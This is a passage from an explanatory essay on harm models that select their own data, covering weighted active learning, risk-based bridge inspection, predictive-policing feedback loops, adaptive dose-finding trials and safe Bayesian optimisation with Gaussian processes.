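where T is the number of examples seen, labelled or not, and Q is 1 if the learner asked and 0 if it did not. On average this equals the candidate's true loss, by the same inverse-probability correction that works for bandit data.

Suppose the robot meets 1,000 slopes in the proportions of the table, asks about every medium slope, and asks about each of the others with probability 0.1. On average it gets 50 labels for medium slopes, 5 for gravel and 90 for the rest. Without weights, the line through the medium slopes is wrong on 5 of these 145 labels (3.4%) and the best line is wrong on 25 (17%), so the robot would keep the worse line even though its random questions have given it labels from the gravel. With weights, the 5 gravel labels count as 50 slopes, so the estimated error rates are 5% and 2.5%, and the robot switches to the best line.

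If the probability of asking about gravel were zero, there would be no gravel labels to weight, and the estimated error of the worse line would be 0%. The probability should therefore have a floor. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below a fixed positive value, the weighted losses of a finite set of candidates converge to the true losses. With p at its floor, the learner may need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning. For a floor of 0.1, that is 200 times as many, though their experiments needed far fewer.

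They also propose a specific way to set p. The learner keeps every candidate whose weighted loss is within a margin Δ of the lowest, and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of these candidates on the new example. Take the loss to be the gap between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome. If the remaining candidates' predictions for a slope range from 10% to 40%, the learner asks with probability 0.3. After t examples, the margin is

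Δ = √((8/t) ln(2t(t+1)|H|²/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates at the start and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

Under this rule, p can reach zero when all remaining candidates give the same answer. The learner still picks a good candidate, because the skipped example would have added the same loss to each of them and so doesn't affect their order. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best candidate is never eliminated, and the chosen candidate's loss is within 2Δ of the best candidate's loss. But if all the remaining candidates are wrong about the skipped examples, their estimated losses are all too low. A safety team that needs to know how often its harm model is wrong, and not just which version is best, still needs the floor on p.

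The guarantee is also loose. With 100 candidates, δ = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, it ensures a loss within about 0.32 of the best candidate's after 10,000 examples, and within 0.04 after a million. The method did much better in practice. In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, the learner requested less than a third of the labels and performed about as well as one that had all of them. A simpler version with a floor of 0.1 requested between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error rate was within one percentage point of ordinary training on four of them and three points lower on the fifth. Noise limits how much active learning can reduce the number of labels needed. In the hardest cases, if even the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, an active learner still needs roughly a tenth of the labels that ordinary learning would.

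Weighting cannot supply detail that the learner never collected. Even if the five gravel labels are weighted to count as fifty slopes, they contain only five labels' worth of information. If some kinds of gravel were safe, the robot would have little chance of learning which. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that every active learner must undersample some areas, so a different model that needs detail there may learn more from random data. A team that replaces its harm model and trains the new one on the old labels could have this problem. Van Tulder and Loog also constructed a dataset in which single outliers with large weights often distorted a classifier, though they found this effect hard to produce on purpose.

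### Why the correction can make a neural network worse

In many applications, the learner has a fixed pool of examples and never asks about the same one twice. Weighting by 1/p alone is then wrong, because the examples that remain in the pool change with every pick. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. If the pool has N examples, the learner will label M of them, and it makes its m-th pick with probability q, the weight of that example is

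v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

An example picked at random has a weight of 1. For the first of ten picks from a pool of 100, the weight is 0.27 if the learner was five times as likely as random sampling to choose the example, and 4.6 if it was one-fifth as likely. The weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss as long as every unlabelled example has some chance of selection. If the learner rules some out, the estimate is too low by the loss they would have contributed.

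Farquhar and colleagues tested whether these weights improve training. They first fitted a straight line to curved data, using a pool of 101 points, five of them in a small cluster away from the rest. The learner was more likely to pick points far from those it had already picked, which overrepresented unusual parts of the data and tilted the line. Over 1,000 runs, the weights removed the bias, and the fitted line came close to the best possible one after a few labels.

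Farquhar and colleagues then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. To make the task more realistic, they gave 10% of the training images random labels and made zeros 100 times as common as nines. The learner started with ten randomly chosen images and their labels, then added one labelled image at a time, favouring images on which plausible versions of the network disagreed. After every three additions, they trained separate networks with and without the weights on the same data. The weights again removed the bias from estimates of a fixed network's loss and made these estimates vary less. But the networks trained with the weights had slightly higher loss and slightly lower accuracy on new images. Results were similar or slightly worse with a balanced set of digits, with pictures of clothing and with another type of network.

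This happens because two biases partly cancel. An active learner picks unusually hard examples, so the average loss on its labels is too high. A large network also fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. For the network trained on digits, these biases were about the same size, and removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias uncorrected. A straight line can hardly overfit, so removing the selection bias clearly helped in that case.

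The weights also did little for large networks in later experiments, and the results suggest further reasons why. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and also found that the correction reduced accuracy, while a training method that accounts for the dependence between successive picks improved it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights changed a deep network's predictions early in training, but that the effect faded after enough passes through the data. A network that can fit every training example has little need to fit one worse in order to fit another better, whatever their weights. Simpler models do have to make such trade-offs, and weighting did correct their imbalances in the same study.

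Uncorrected sampling also often does no damage, and it can help. *Hierarchical Sampling* shows that uncertainty sampling can get stuck, but does not show that it usually does. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling for marking regions in images. On two datasets, uncertainty sampling was never significantly worse, and it helped most when one class was rare in the unlabelled pool. This is encouraging for harm models because harm is usually rare, but average accuracy can hide errors on a small group that the learner never asks about.

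The case for weights is much stronger when testing a finished model, because overfitting to the test labels is no longer a concern. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for this purpose, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) confirms their advice. In its experiments, with 1,000 trials each, estimates from actively chosen labels were biased without weighting and almost unbiased with it. So a developer can reasonably train a large harm model on unweighted labels, but should not treat the unweighted error on those labels as the model's error rate.

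### Inspecting where a mistake would cost most

An engineer who looks after a bridge cares less about labelling its condition correctly than about repairing it in time. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, therefore choose inspections by the expected loss that they could prevent. Sensors measure the structure, a classifier estimates its condition, and a computer program decides whether to repair it. An inspection reveals the true condition, which also becomes a new training label. The program orders an inspection when

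expected value with the condition known − expected value without knowing it > cost of inspection.

The left side is the expected value of perfect information, the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the condition before acting.

In their first case study, a repair costs 30, a failed structure costs 75, a working one earns up to 10, and an inspection costs 7. Suppose that the classifier has narrowed the condition down to significant damage or critical damage. With significant damage, it is better to wait, at an expected value of −11. With critical damage, the structure has failed and the program should repair it. The study's payoffs and deterioration rates give these expected values:

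| Chance of critical damage | Do nothing | Repair | Act with the condition known | Value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −14.2 | −20.1 | −11.5 | 2.7 |
| 15% | −20.6 | −20.2 | −12.5 | 7.7 |
| 50% | −43.0 | −20.5 | −15.9 | 4.5 |

The program inspects only when the chance of critical damage is between about 13% and 23%. Uncertainty sampling would choose a structure with a 50% chance, where the classifier is least certain. Inspecting that structure could show that it is better to wait, but that possibility is worth only 4.5, which is less than the inspection costs, so the program repairs without inspecting. If the only doubt is whether a structure is undamaged or has minor damage, inspection is worth nothing, because the program would leave the structure alone either way.

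This focus makes the labels less representative than those of ordinary active learning. Many examples are informative about the condition, but only some could change a decision, so the program labels examples from a narrower region. In the case study, the simulated data passed through all four conditions six times, and each condition made up about a quarter of the total. But over 1,000 runs, significant damage made up about 80% of the labels at its peak.

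The program's decisions at first improved faster than with random inspections, but they slowly got worse as it collected more labels, and eventually random inspections led to better decisions. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the type of classifier, which describes each condition as a cluster of sensor readings and estimates how common it is from the labels. The classifier therefore overestimates how common a condition is when the program inspects it often. Here, that error would make the classifier more likely to label doubtful readings as significant damage, for which the program does nothing, and less likely to label them as critical damage. The classifier was also overconfident about unusual readings, which it tended to assign to conditions the program had rarely inspected. Hughes and colleagues warn that if those conditions are harmless, the program could ignore extreme damage.

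Inverse-probability weights can't repair this, because the probability that the rule orders an inspection is always 0 or 1. Hughes and colleagues tried two other remedies. One uses the classifier to predict labels for the uninspected readings, then trains it on those predictions as well. With this remedy, the proportions in the simulation returned to about a quarter each, the program ordered fewer inspections, and its decisions no longer got worse.

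The remedy failed on data from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which researchers monitored for a year and deliberately damaged before its demolition. The bridge's readings did not form the neat clusters that the classifier assumed, and readings from different conditions overlapped. The classifier's guesses were biased as a result, and training on them reinforced the bias. With the remedy, the program made worse decisions and ordered more inspections than without it.

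The other remedy was a classifier that learns the boundaries between conditions directly and makes no assumption about the shape of each cloud. In both case studies it led to better decisions with fewer inspections, and the late decline disappeared. The labels were still unrepresentative, with significant damage making up about 60% of them in the simulation, but the classifier needed good data mainly near the boundaries, where the program was already inspecting. Its predictions were also uncertain for readings far from its data, so unusual readings triggered inspections. On the bridge, it never learned to separate early damage from advanced damage reliably, but this did no harm because both called for maintenance.

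### Patrols that return to where they found crime

Some systems seek out predicted harm. Predictive policing software sends patrols where it predicts the most crime, then learns from what the patrols find. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show how frequent visits can worsen an estimate that is already too high, whereas they would correct the delivery robot's estimate for a route.

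In one model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the number of each color represents past recorded crimes in that area.

1. The officer draws a ball at random, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
3. If the officer discovers one, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

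The goal is for each area's share of the balls, and so of the patrols, to match its share of the crime. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, however, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

An area with more balls therefore gets more visits, and those visits add more balls. This happens because the urn counts crimes without dividing them by visits. The delivery robot avoids the problem by dividing its falls by its crossings.

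When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every share between 0 and 1 equally likely. Starting with 609 red and 379 black balls keeps the share close to 62%, when it should be 50%. The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100% whatever the starting numbers, when it should be about 52%.

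Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record wherever the officer goes, but they don't remove it. Using estimated rates of drug use, Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols split between the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The one with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It ended up with all of them when the simulation used only crimes discovered by officers, and their formula for its long-run share gives about 60% when discovered and reported crimes are weighted equally.

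The correction discards some of the discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball for the visited area only if the second ball has the other area's colour. The chance of adding a red ball each day is then (n_A/n) × λ_A × (n_B/n), and the chance of adding a black one is (n_B/n) × λ_B × (n_A/n), where n is the total number of balls. The patrol factors are the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, but it loses data. With patrols split 90 to 10, the more visited area loses 90% of its discoveries and the other loses 10%, so if the crime rates are equal, only 18% of all discoveries enter the record.

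The same filter can be applied to the input of existing software without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. The patrol shares fluctuated widely and did not approach the correct ones until the filter was added, after which they fluctuated around the correct ones, though still with a lot of noise.

Both the model and the correction assume that the crime officers discover and the crime residents report are each proportional to the crime that occurs. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution may then fail. If officers noticed half as large a share of the crimes in area A as in area B, the corrected urn would learn the rates of discovery and underestimate A's danger relative to B's by half.

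## Dose-finding trials that settle on the wrong dose

Researchers who give a new cancer drug to people for the first time also learn about harm from the doses they choose to try, and each observation comes from a patient. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual set-up of such a phase I trial. The researchers pick a handful of doses, define which side effects count as dose-limiting (here called toxic reactions), and set a target rate for them, often between 20% and 35%. The maximum tolerated dose is the one whose true rate of toxic reactions is closest to the target.

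The researchers want the highest tolerable dose because they expect both the benefit and the side effects of most cancer drugs to rise with the dose. A false alarm about side effects therefore hurts patients too, by leaving them on a dose too weak to help.

Most phase I trials use a rule called 3+3. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a toxic reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one reacts, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more react, the trial stops and recommends the next lower dose. The rule has no target toxicity rate, and it uses only results from the current dose.

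### One curve for all doses

In *Continual reassessment method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed using all the results to estimate the risk at every dose.

1. Before the trial, clinicians guess the risk of a toxic reaction at each dose. Call the guess for dose i αᵢ.
2. The harm model is a curve with one adjustable number a, which puts the risk at dose i at αᵢ^a. At a = 1 the curve equals the guesses, and a smaller a raises the risk at every dose.
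3. After each patient or group, a program re-estimates a from all the results so far.
4. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Many trials add a rule against skipping untested doses on the way up.
5. At the end, the trial recommends the dose that the next patient would have received.

O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, work through a simulated trial with six doses and a target of 20%. None of the three patients on dose 1 or the three on dose 2 had a toxic reaction, but two of the three on dose 3 did. The value of *a* that makes these results most probable is 0.715. If all three patients on dose 3 had reacted, the same calculation would give 0.524, as shown in the last column of the table.

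| Dose | Starting guess | Estimate after 2 of 3 react to dose 3 | Estimate after 3 of 3 react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 43% |
| 4 | 35% | 47% | 58% |
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 6 | 70% | 77% | 83% |

With two reactions observed, the trial gave the tenth patient dose 2. This was the right dose in the simulation, with a true risk of 22%, and the trial stayed at it until it ended after 16 patients.

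Suppose instead that dose 3 were the right one and the reactions were bad luck. After two reactions, the trial would need only two harmless results in a row at dose 2 to return to dose 3. After three, it would drop to dose 1, and it would need one harmless result there and eight in a row at dose 2 before it tried dose 3 again. If dose 2 has a true risk of 10%, the chance that eight patients in a row avoid a reaction is only 43%. Each reaction takes about seven more harmless results to offset, so a trial of 25 patients could easily end before it returned to dose 3.

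The curve at least lets good results at dose 2 lower the estimate for dose 3. Without it, the trial can permanently avoid the right dose. Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, describe a design that estimates each dose's risk mainly from results at that dose. If every patient in the first group at the right dose has a reaction, the estimate there is 100% and the design never tries that dose again, which is an example of the hot stove effect.

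### When the curve has the wrong shape

The curve can also keep a trial on the wrong dose, however many patients it treats. Suppose the true risk is 15% at dose 2 and 20% at dose 3. After many patients at dose 2, the curve fits the 15% there exactly but puts the risk at dose 3 at 32%. So the trial stays at dose 2 and never corrects its overestimate for dose 3. If chance early results had led the trial to settle on dose 3 instead, it would have estimated the risk there correctly at 20% and stayed.

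A trial can settle on too high a dose in the same way. If the true risks were 20% at dose 2 and 27% at dose 3, a trial that had settled on dose 3 would estimate the risk at dose 2 as 11%, too far below the target, and would keep giving patients the more toxic dose.

A better-shaped curve would fix these cases, but Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) prove in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design can fix every case. If the only assumption is that risk rises with dose, no design can guarantee for every possible curve that everyone gets the right dose from some patient onwards. So a design that always gives the next patient the dose currently estimated to be best may never settle on the right one, even with unlimited patients.

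The proof compares two drugs whose risks differ at only one dose. Suppose the target risk is 20%. Both drugs have a 15% risk at dose 2, but at dose 3 the risk is 40% for drug A and 20% for drug B. The right dose is therefore dose 2 for drug A and dose 3 for drug B.

1. Suppose that some design always ends up on the right dose. With drug A, it must at some point start giving everyone dose 2. So there is a finite record of results, with a positive chance of occurring, after which the design may never leave dose 2.
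2. The same record can occur with drug B, because every dose of either drug harms some patients and spares others.
3. After that record, all new results come from dose 2, where the drugs are identical. The design therefore has the same chance of staying on dose 2 forever with drug B, for which dose 2 is wrong.

The same reasoning applies if researchers assume a curve with two or more adjustable numbers, because results from a single dose can determine only one of them. It doesn't apply to a curve with one adjustable number and the correct shape, because the risk at one dose then determines the risk at all the others.

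The method can also succeed with a curve of the wrong shape. Shen and O'Quigley proved in 1996 that it converges on the right dose under certain conditions. Oron and colleagues explain that the most restrictive condition is that fitting the curve exactly to the true risk at any single dose must point to the right dose. In the example above, fitting it at dose 2 points to dose 2, which is the wrong dose, so the condition fails. Oron and Hoff (2012) report in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* that most randomly generated risk curves failed to meet the conditions. They also cite a weaker guarantee that may be enough in practice. If designers choose the starting guesses by a particular procedure, the trial will settle on a dose whose risk lies within a chosen interval around the target.

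### The same patients in a different order

These results concern trials that never end, whereas most phase I trials treat 10 to 40 patients. Oron and Hoff simulated trials of that size, with six doses and 16 groups of two patients, and ran each setting 1,000 times. In one setting, an average of about 8.5 of the 15 groups after the first received the right dose, and the most common number was 11. But in 14% of the runs, two or fewer of those groups received it. In another setting, the trial started on the right dose, but a fifth of the runs left it immediately and never returned.

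Some of this spread could have come from samples with unusually sensitive or tough patients. To check, Oron and Hoff gave each simulated patient a fixed threshold, the dose at which that patient would react, and reran the trials with the same 32 patients in shuffled order. The spread was about as large as before, so it came mainly from the order in which patients arrived.

They attribute this to the rule that every group must get the dose currently estimated to be best. After a few groups, one more result seldom changes the estimate enough to change the dose, even though the estimate is still very imprecise. About half of the runs had given the same dose to five groups in a row by the eighth group, and 80% to 90% had done so by the twelfth. Runs that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the right dose. Researchers could therefore be misled if they treat repeated use of one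 dose as a sign of success or as a reason to stop the trial.

The starting assumptions also matter at this size. When the highest dose was the right one, the method selected it in 41% of runs with a prior that favoured higher doses, but in only 7% with a prior that favoured lower ones.

Despite this, the method does well on average. In *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods*, Iasonos and Wages (2020) report simulations of 18 settings with 20 to 30 patients each. The method picked the right dose 59.5% of the time. An ideal design, given each patient's reaction to every dose, would have picked it 65.5% of the time. According to Wheeler and colleagues, many studies have found that the method picks the right dose more often than 3+3 and treats more patients at or near that dose.

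Iasonos and Wages also summarise a review of 53 real trials that used the method or a variant. On average, 18% of patients had toxic reactions, and only 19% received more than the maximum tolerated dose. The review classed three trials as problematic. These results are good evidence that the method is safe in practice, but weaker evidence that it finds the right dose. Nobody knows the true maximum tolerated dose in a real trial, so the review had to rely on each trial's own estimate.

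One of the three problematic trials shows how a bad starting curve can lead a model to underestimate harm. None of the first 16 patients had a toxic reaction, so the researchers jumped from dose 4 to dose 7, where the next two patients both reacted. The method still recommended going up to dose 9, because the starting guesses had put the risk at only 5% for dose 7 and 17% for dose 9, and the model's one adjustable number could not correct the curve's shape. The researchers paused the trial and changed the model.

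### Why a more flexible curve can make things worse

The researchers in that trial added a second adjustable parameter to correct the badly shaped curve. They also penalised toxicity more heavily, and with the new model they moved the next patients down to dose 6. But Iasonos, Wages and colleagues (2016), in *Dimension of model parameter space and operating characteristics in adaptive dose-finding studies*, find that extra parameters usually make the right dose harder to identify and can leave a trial stuck on the wrong one.

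Iasonos and Wages give an example from NeuSTART, a trial with five doses and a target reaction rate of 10%. None of three patients reacted to dose 1, and one of three reacted to dose 2. A two-parameter model would then recommend dose 1 for every later patient, no matter how those patients responded to it.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match the results at dose 1 without changing its estimate of the risk at dose 2. That estimate stays at about one in three, far above the target, even if a hundred patients take dose 1 without harm. With one adjustable number, each harmless result at dose 1 would lower the estimate for dose 2, and the trial would eventually return to dose 2 after abandoning it. That return depends on the curve's assumption about how the risks at different doses are related.

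Adding patients does not help the flexible, two-parameter model if they all get the same dose. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that infinitely many pairs of parameter values then fit the results equally well. They also show that the second parameter can be estimated if the trial keeps randomising patients between a dose just below the target and one just above it.

### Designs that keep visiting neighbouring doses

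In *The Randomized CRM*, Koopmeiners and Wey (2014) add randomness to the continual reassessment method (CRM). When the standard method would repeat the last dose, their version chooses randomly among that dose and its two neighbours, with each dose's chance proportional to the model's current probability that it is the right one. The trial therefore explores more when the model is less certain.

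They compared the two versions in six settings, with 1,000 simulated trials each and up to 15 groups of three patients per trial. The chance of picking the right dose differed by at most five percentage points, and the average number of toxic reactions differed by less than half a reaction per trial. The number of groups on the right dose varied less between trials. In one setting, its standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while its average fell only from 6.5 to 6.0. But in another, the average fell from 8.3 to 6.6, so about five fewer patients per trial got the right dose.

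This version uses the same curve to decide how much to explore. If a curve of the wrong shape gives a very low probability that a neighbouring dose is the right one, the chance of trying that dose can shrink so quickly that the trial stops testing it.

Azriel and colleagues propose a design that avoids settling on the wrong dose. It estimates the risk at each dose, assuming nothing about the curve's shape except that risk rises with the dose, and then finds the two neighbouring doses on either side of the target. The k-th time it chooses between the same two doses, it gives the apparently worse one with probability 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the design never stops testing either dose. But the chance of giving the apparently worse dose falls towards zero, so the chance that a patient gets the right dose approaches 100%.

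For small trials, they slow this decline so that the design explores more at first. With 50 simulated patients and a target of 20%, their best version found the right dose 33% of the time when the risk rose slowly with the dose, compared with 27% for the continual reassessment method. On a steeper curve, both methods found it about 59% of the time. But Oron and Hoff found that this design did not reduce the variation in how many patients got the right dose.

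Up-and-down designs reduce this problem because they don't use a harm model to choose doses. In one version, two patients get a dose, and the next two get one dose higher if neither reacts badly and one dose lower otherwise. If the risk of a bad reaction at the current dose is p, the trial moves up with probability (1 − p)², which equals one half when p is about 29%. The trial therefore keeps moving around the dose with that risk, and a bad result early on has no direct influence on later choices. The researchers estimate the risks from all the results when the trial ends.

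Oron and Hoff compared a one-patient-at-a-time version with the continual reassessment method on 2,000 random risk curves, with 25 patients and a target of 30%.

| Share of simulated trials | Reassessment, 7 doses | Up-and-down, 7 doses | Reassessment, 4 doses | Up-and-down, 4 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right dose | 53% | 51% | 75% | 77% |
| Gave the right dose to at least half of the patients* | 43% | 12% | 71% | 36% |
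| Gave it to fewer patients than an equal split among doses would* | 29% | 14% | 18% | 4% |

*Not counting the first patient.

The two designs were about equally good at finding the right dose. The continual reassessment method was much more likely to treat most patients at the right dose, but also more likely to treat very few at that dose. Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, also conclude that up-and-down designs perform about as well as newer methods and are generally more robust.

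### Is it wrong to give a patient the second-best dose?

All of these remedies sometimes give a patient a dose other than the one that currently looks best. O'Quigley and Conaway object that patients in a trial must themselves receive the best available treatment. Shu and O'Quigley, quoted by Azriel and colleagues, are stricter still and consider it unacceptable to optimise for anything except the best estimated treatment for the next patient or group. The concern is serious because these patients are ill and may be harmed by too much of the drug or get no benefit from too little.

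Azriel and colleagues reply that supporters of the requirement have to justify its risk. If every patient gets the dose that looks best, the trial may settle on the wrong one, and later patients in the trial will then get the wrong dose, as will everyone who takes the drug afterwards. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) describes most model-based designs as myopic because they choose each dose for the next patient without regard to later ones.

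A patient assigned the second-best dose can also give up little expected benefit when the evidence is thin. In the worked example, after the tenth patient took dose 2 without a reaction, the estimated risks were 13% at dose 2 and 29% at dose 3. Dose 2 was closer to the 20% target by less than three percentage points. Even after 16 patients, the 90% confidence interval for the risk at dose 2 ran from 7% to 39%.

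This reply is weaker when the estimates are clearly different, or when the exploratory dose is the more toxic one. In the simulations with seven doses, the up-and-down design would have reduced the chance that very few patients got the right dose, but it would also have greatly reduced the chance that most of them did. Koopmeiners and Wey suggest a compromise that adds a penalty for overdosing to the random choice, so that a trial would explore lower doses more freely than higher ones.

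## Safe Bayesian optimisation, where the loop comes with a guarantee

A dose-finding trial can settle on the wrong dose because the curve used to judge untested doses may have the wrong shape. Safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses a far more flexible curve and tracks its uncertainty at every point, provides the strongest case for trusting a harm model that determines which data it learns from. If the method's assumptions hold, an agent can use the curve to choose its own experiments, and the chance that it ever tries anything unsafe stays below a limit its designers set in advance.

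Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the best settings of a machine in as few trials as possible. It often tests settings far from the familiar ones because those trials are the most informative, but on a real machine they can cause a crash early on. The safe version searches only within a safe set, the settings that the harm model currently certifies as safe enough to try.

### Gaussian processes

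A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Before any trials, the value at each setting has a normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets the covariance between the values at any two settings. A common kernel shrinks as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale, so values at nearby settings are strongly correlated. A measurement therefore shifts the estimates for neighbouring settings and makes them more certain, but has almost no effect several length scales away.

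After some measurements, the process gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting x:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the measured values, K holds the covariances between the measured settings, k lists the covariances between x and each measured setting, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. Only the first formula contains y, so as long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, σ depends on where the agent has measured and not on what it found there.

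### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the original algorithm of this kind. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), and a low score means harm. The agent looks for the highest score but must never try a setting whose score is below a threshold h.

1. The designers supply at least one setting that they know to be safe.
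2. After each trial, the program computes a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ for every setting. A larger β makes the agent more cautious.
3. The program certifies new settings. It starts from a setting it has already certified, takes the lower bound there, and subtracts L times the distance to the new setting, where L is a cap on how steeply the score can change. If the result is still at least h, the new setting joins the safe set.
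4. Within the safe set, the program finds the settings that could turn out to be the best, and those that could enlarge the safe set if their scores turned out high.
5. The agent tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

Searching for settings that could enlarge the safe set helps in practice. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have let it certify better ones.

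*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) simplifies step 3 by removing L and certifying a setting when the setting's own lower bound is at least h. The following example uses this version with β = 2.

Suppose a delivery robot can set its walking speed in steps of 0.5 km/h. Its score is a stability margin, which is how many degrees it is from tipping over, and the threshold is 0. Before any trials, the Gaussian process has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees at every speed. The length scale is 1 km/h, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The designers know that 2 km/h is safe. The robot measures a margin of 12 degrees at that speed, and later 11 degrees at 2.5 km/h.

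| Speed (km/h) | Estimate after the trial at 2 | Lower bound | Estimate after the trial at 2.5 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 3.0 | 7.2 | −8.7 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 3.9 | −15.1 | 4.6 | −9.0 |

After the trial at 2 km/h, the lower bound at 2.5 km/h is just above zero, so the program certifies that speed but not 3 km/h. The trial at 2.5 km/h then raises the lower bound at 3 km/h to 1.2, and the program certifies 3 km/h although the robot has never walked that fast. If the robot had measured only 2 degrees at 2.5 km/h, the estimate at 3 km/h would have dropped to about −5 and the robot would not have tried that speed. It can therefore detect some dangers from the trend before it reaches them, whereas the robot that estimated each route separately had to fall to detect them.

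The value of β matters a lot. With β = 3, the lower bound at 2.5 km/h after the first trial would be −3.9, so the robot would never leave 2 km/h, however often it confirmed the 12-degree margin there.

### What the guarantee says

The proof depends on choosing β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every setting x and after every trial, all at once.

Sui and colleagues prove that if this condition and the cap on steepness hold, every setting the agent ever tries scores at least h. They also prove that after a finite number of trials, which depends on the problem, the setting the agent recommends scores within a chosen ε of the best score it could safely reach. The probability δ covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.01 there is at most a 1% chance of even one unsafe trial, no matter how many trials the agent makes.

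Self-chosen data do no damage here because the bounds hold "all at once". Ten independent 95% intervals would have only a 60% chance of all being right, and an agent that looks for the safest option tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. If the bounds hold for every setting at every moment, the agent has no misleading setting to pick. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, point out that the guarantee would hold even if an adversary had chosen the function, as long as the function met the assumptions. They also extend SafeOpt to safety limits that are separate from the performance score, because the two often conflict. For example, a drone's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle.

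The guarantee is weaker for false alarms. The agent corrects them only for settings it can reach through a chain of certified ones. If the robot's legs shook dangerously between 3 and 4 km/h but worked perfectly at 5, the agent would never discover that 5 was safe. The best score it could safely reach would be the best one below 3 km/h.

The proof needs the following assumptions.

- **The kernel is right.** The designers have to choose its form and length scale, and the true function must belong to the family of functions that this kernel can build.
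- **The function's complexity has a known limit.** This limit, B, is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the mathematical name for that family.
- **The noise is well behaved.** It averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and the designers know a limit on its size or spread.
- **The start is safe.** At least one setting must be safe to try before the agent has any data.
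- **The cap on steepness is valid,** in versions that use one.

Roughly, a function's RKHS norm grows when the function is large or changes quickly relative to the kernel's length scale. For the kernel above with a height of 1, a function that equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another, one length scale away, has a norm of at least 2.3. If the settings are only a tenth of a length scale apart, the norm is at least 20, so a function that drops suddenly into danger must have a large norm.

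The norm bound goes directly into β. For a single score function, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to

B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is a limit on the spread of the noise and γ measures how much the trials so far could at most have revealed about the function. So β is always larger than B. If B is too small, the bounds can be too narrow from the beginning, and the guarantee no longer applies.

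### The quadrotor experiments

The early demonstration on a real robot used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the algorithm tune the two numbers that set how the drone corrects its position and speed along one direction. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and the program scored its performance over five seconds. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. With the starting combination, the drone flew poorly but stably.

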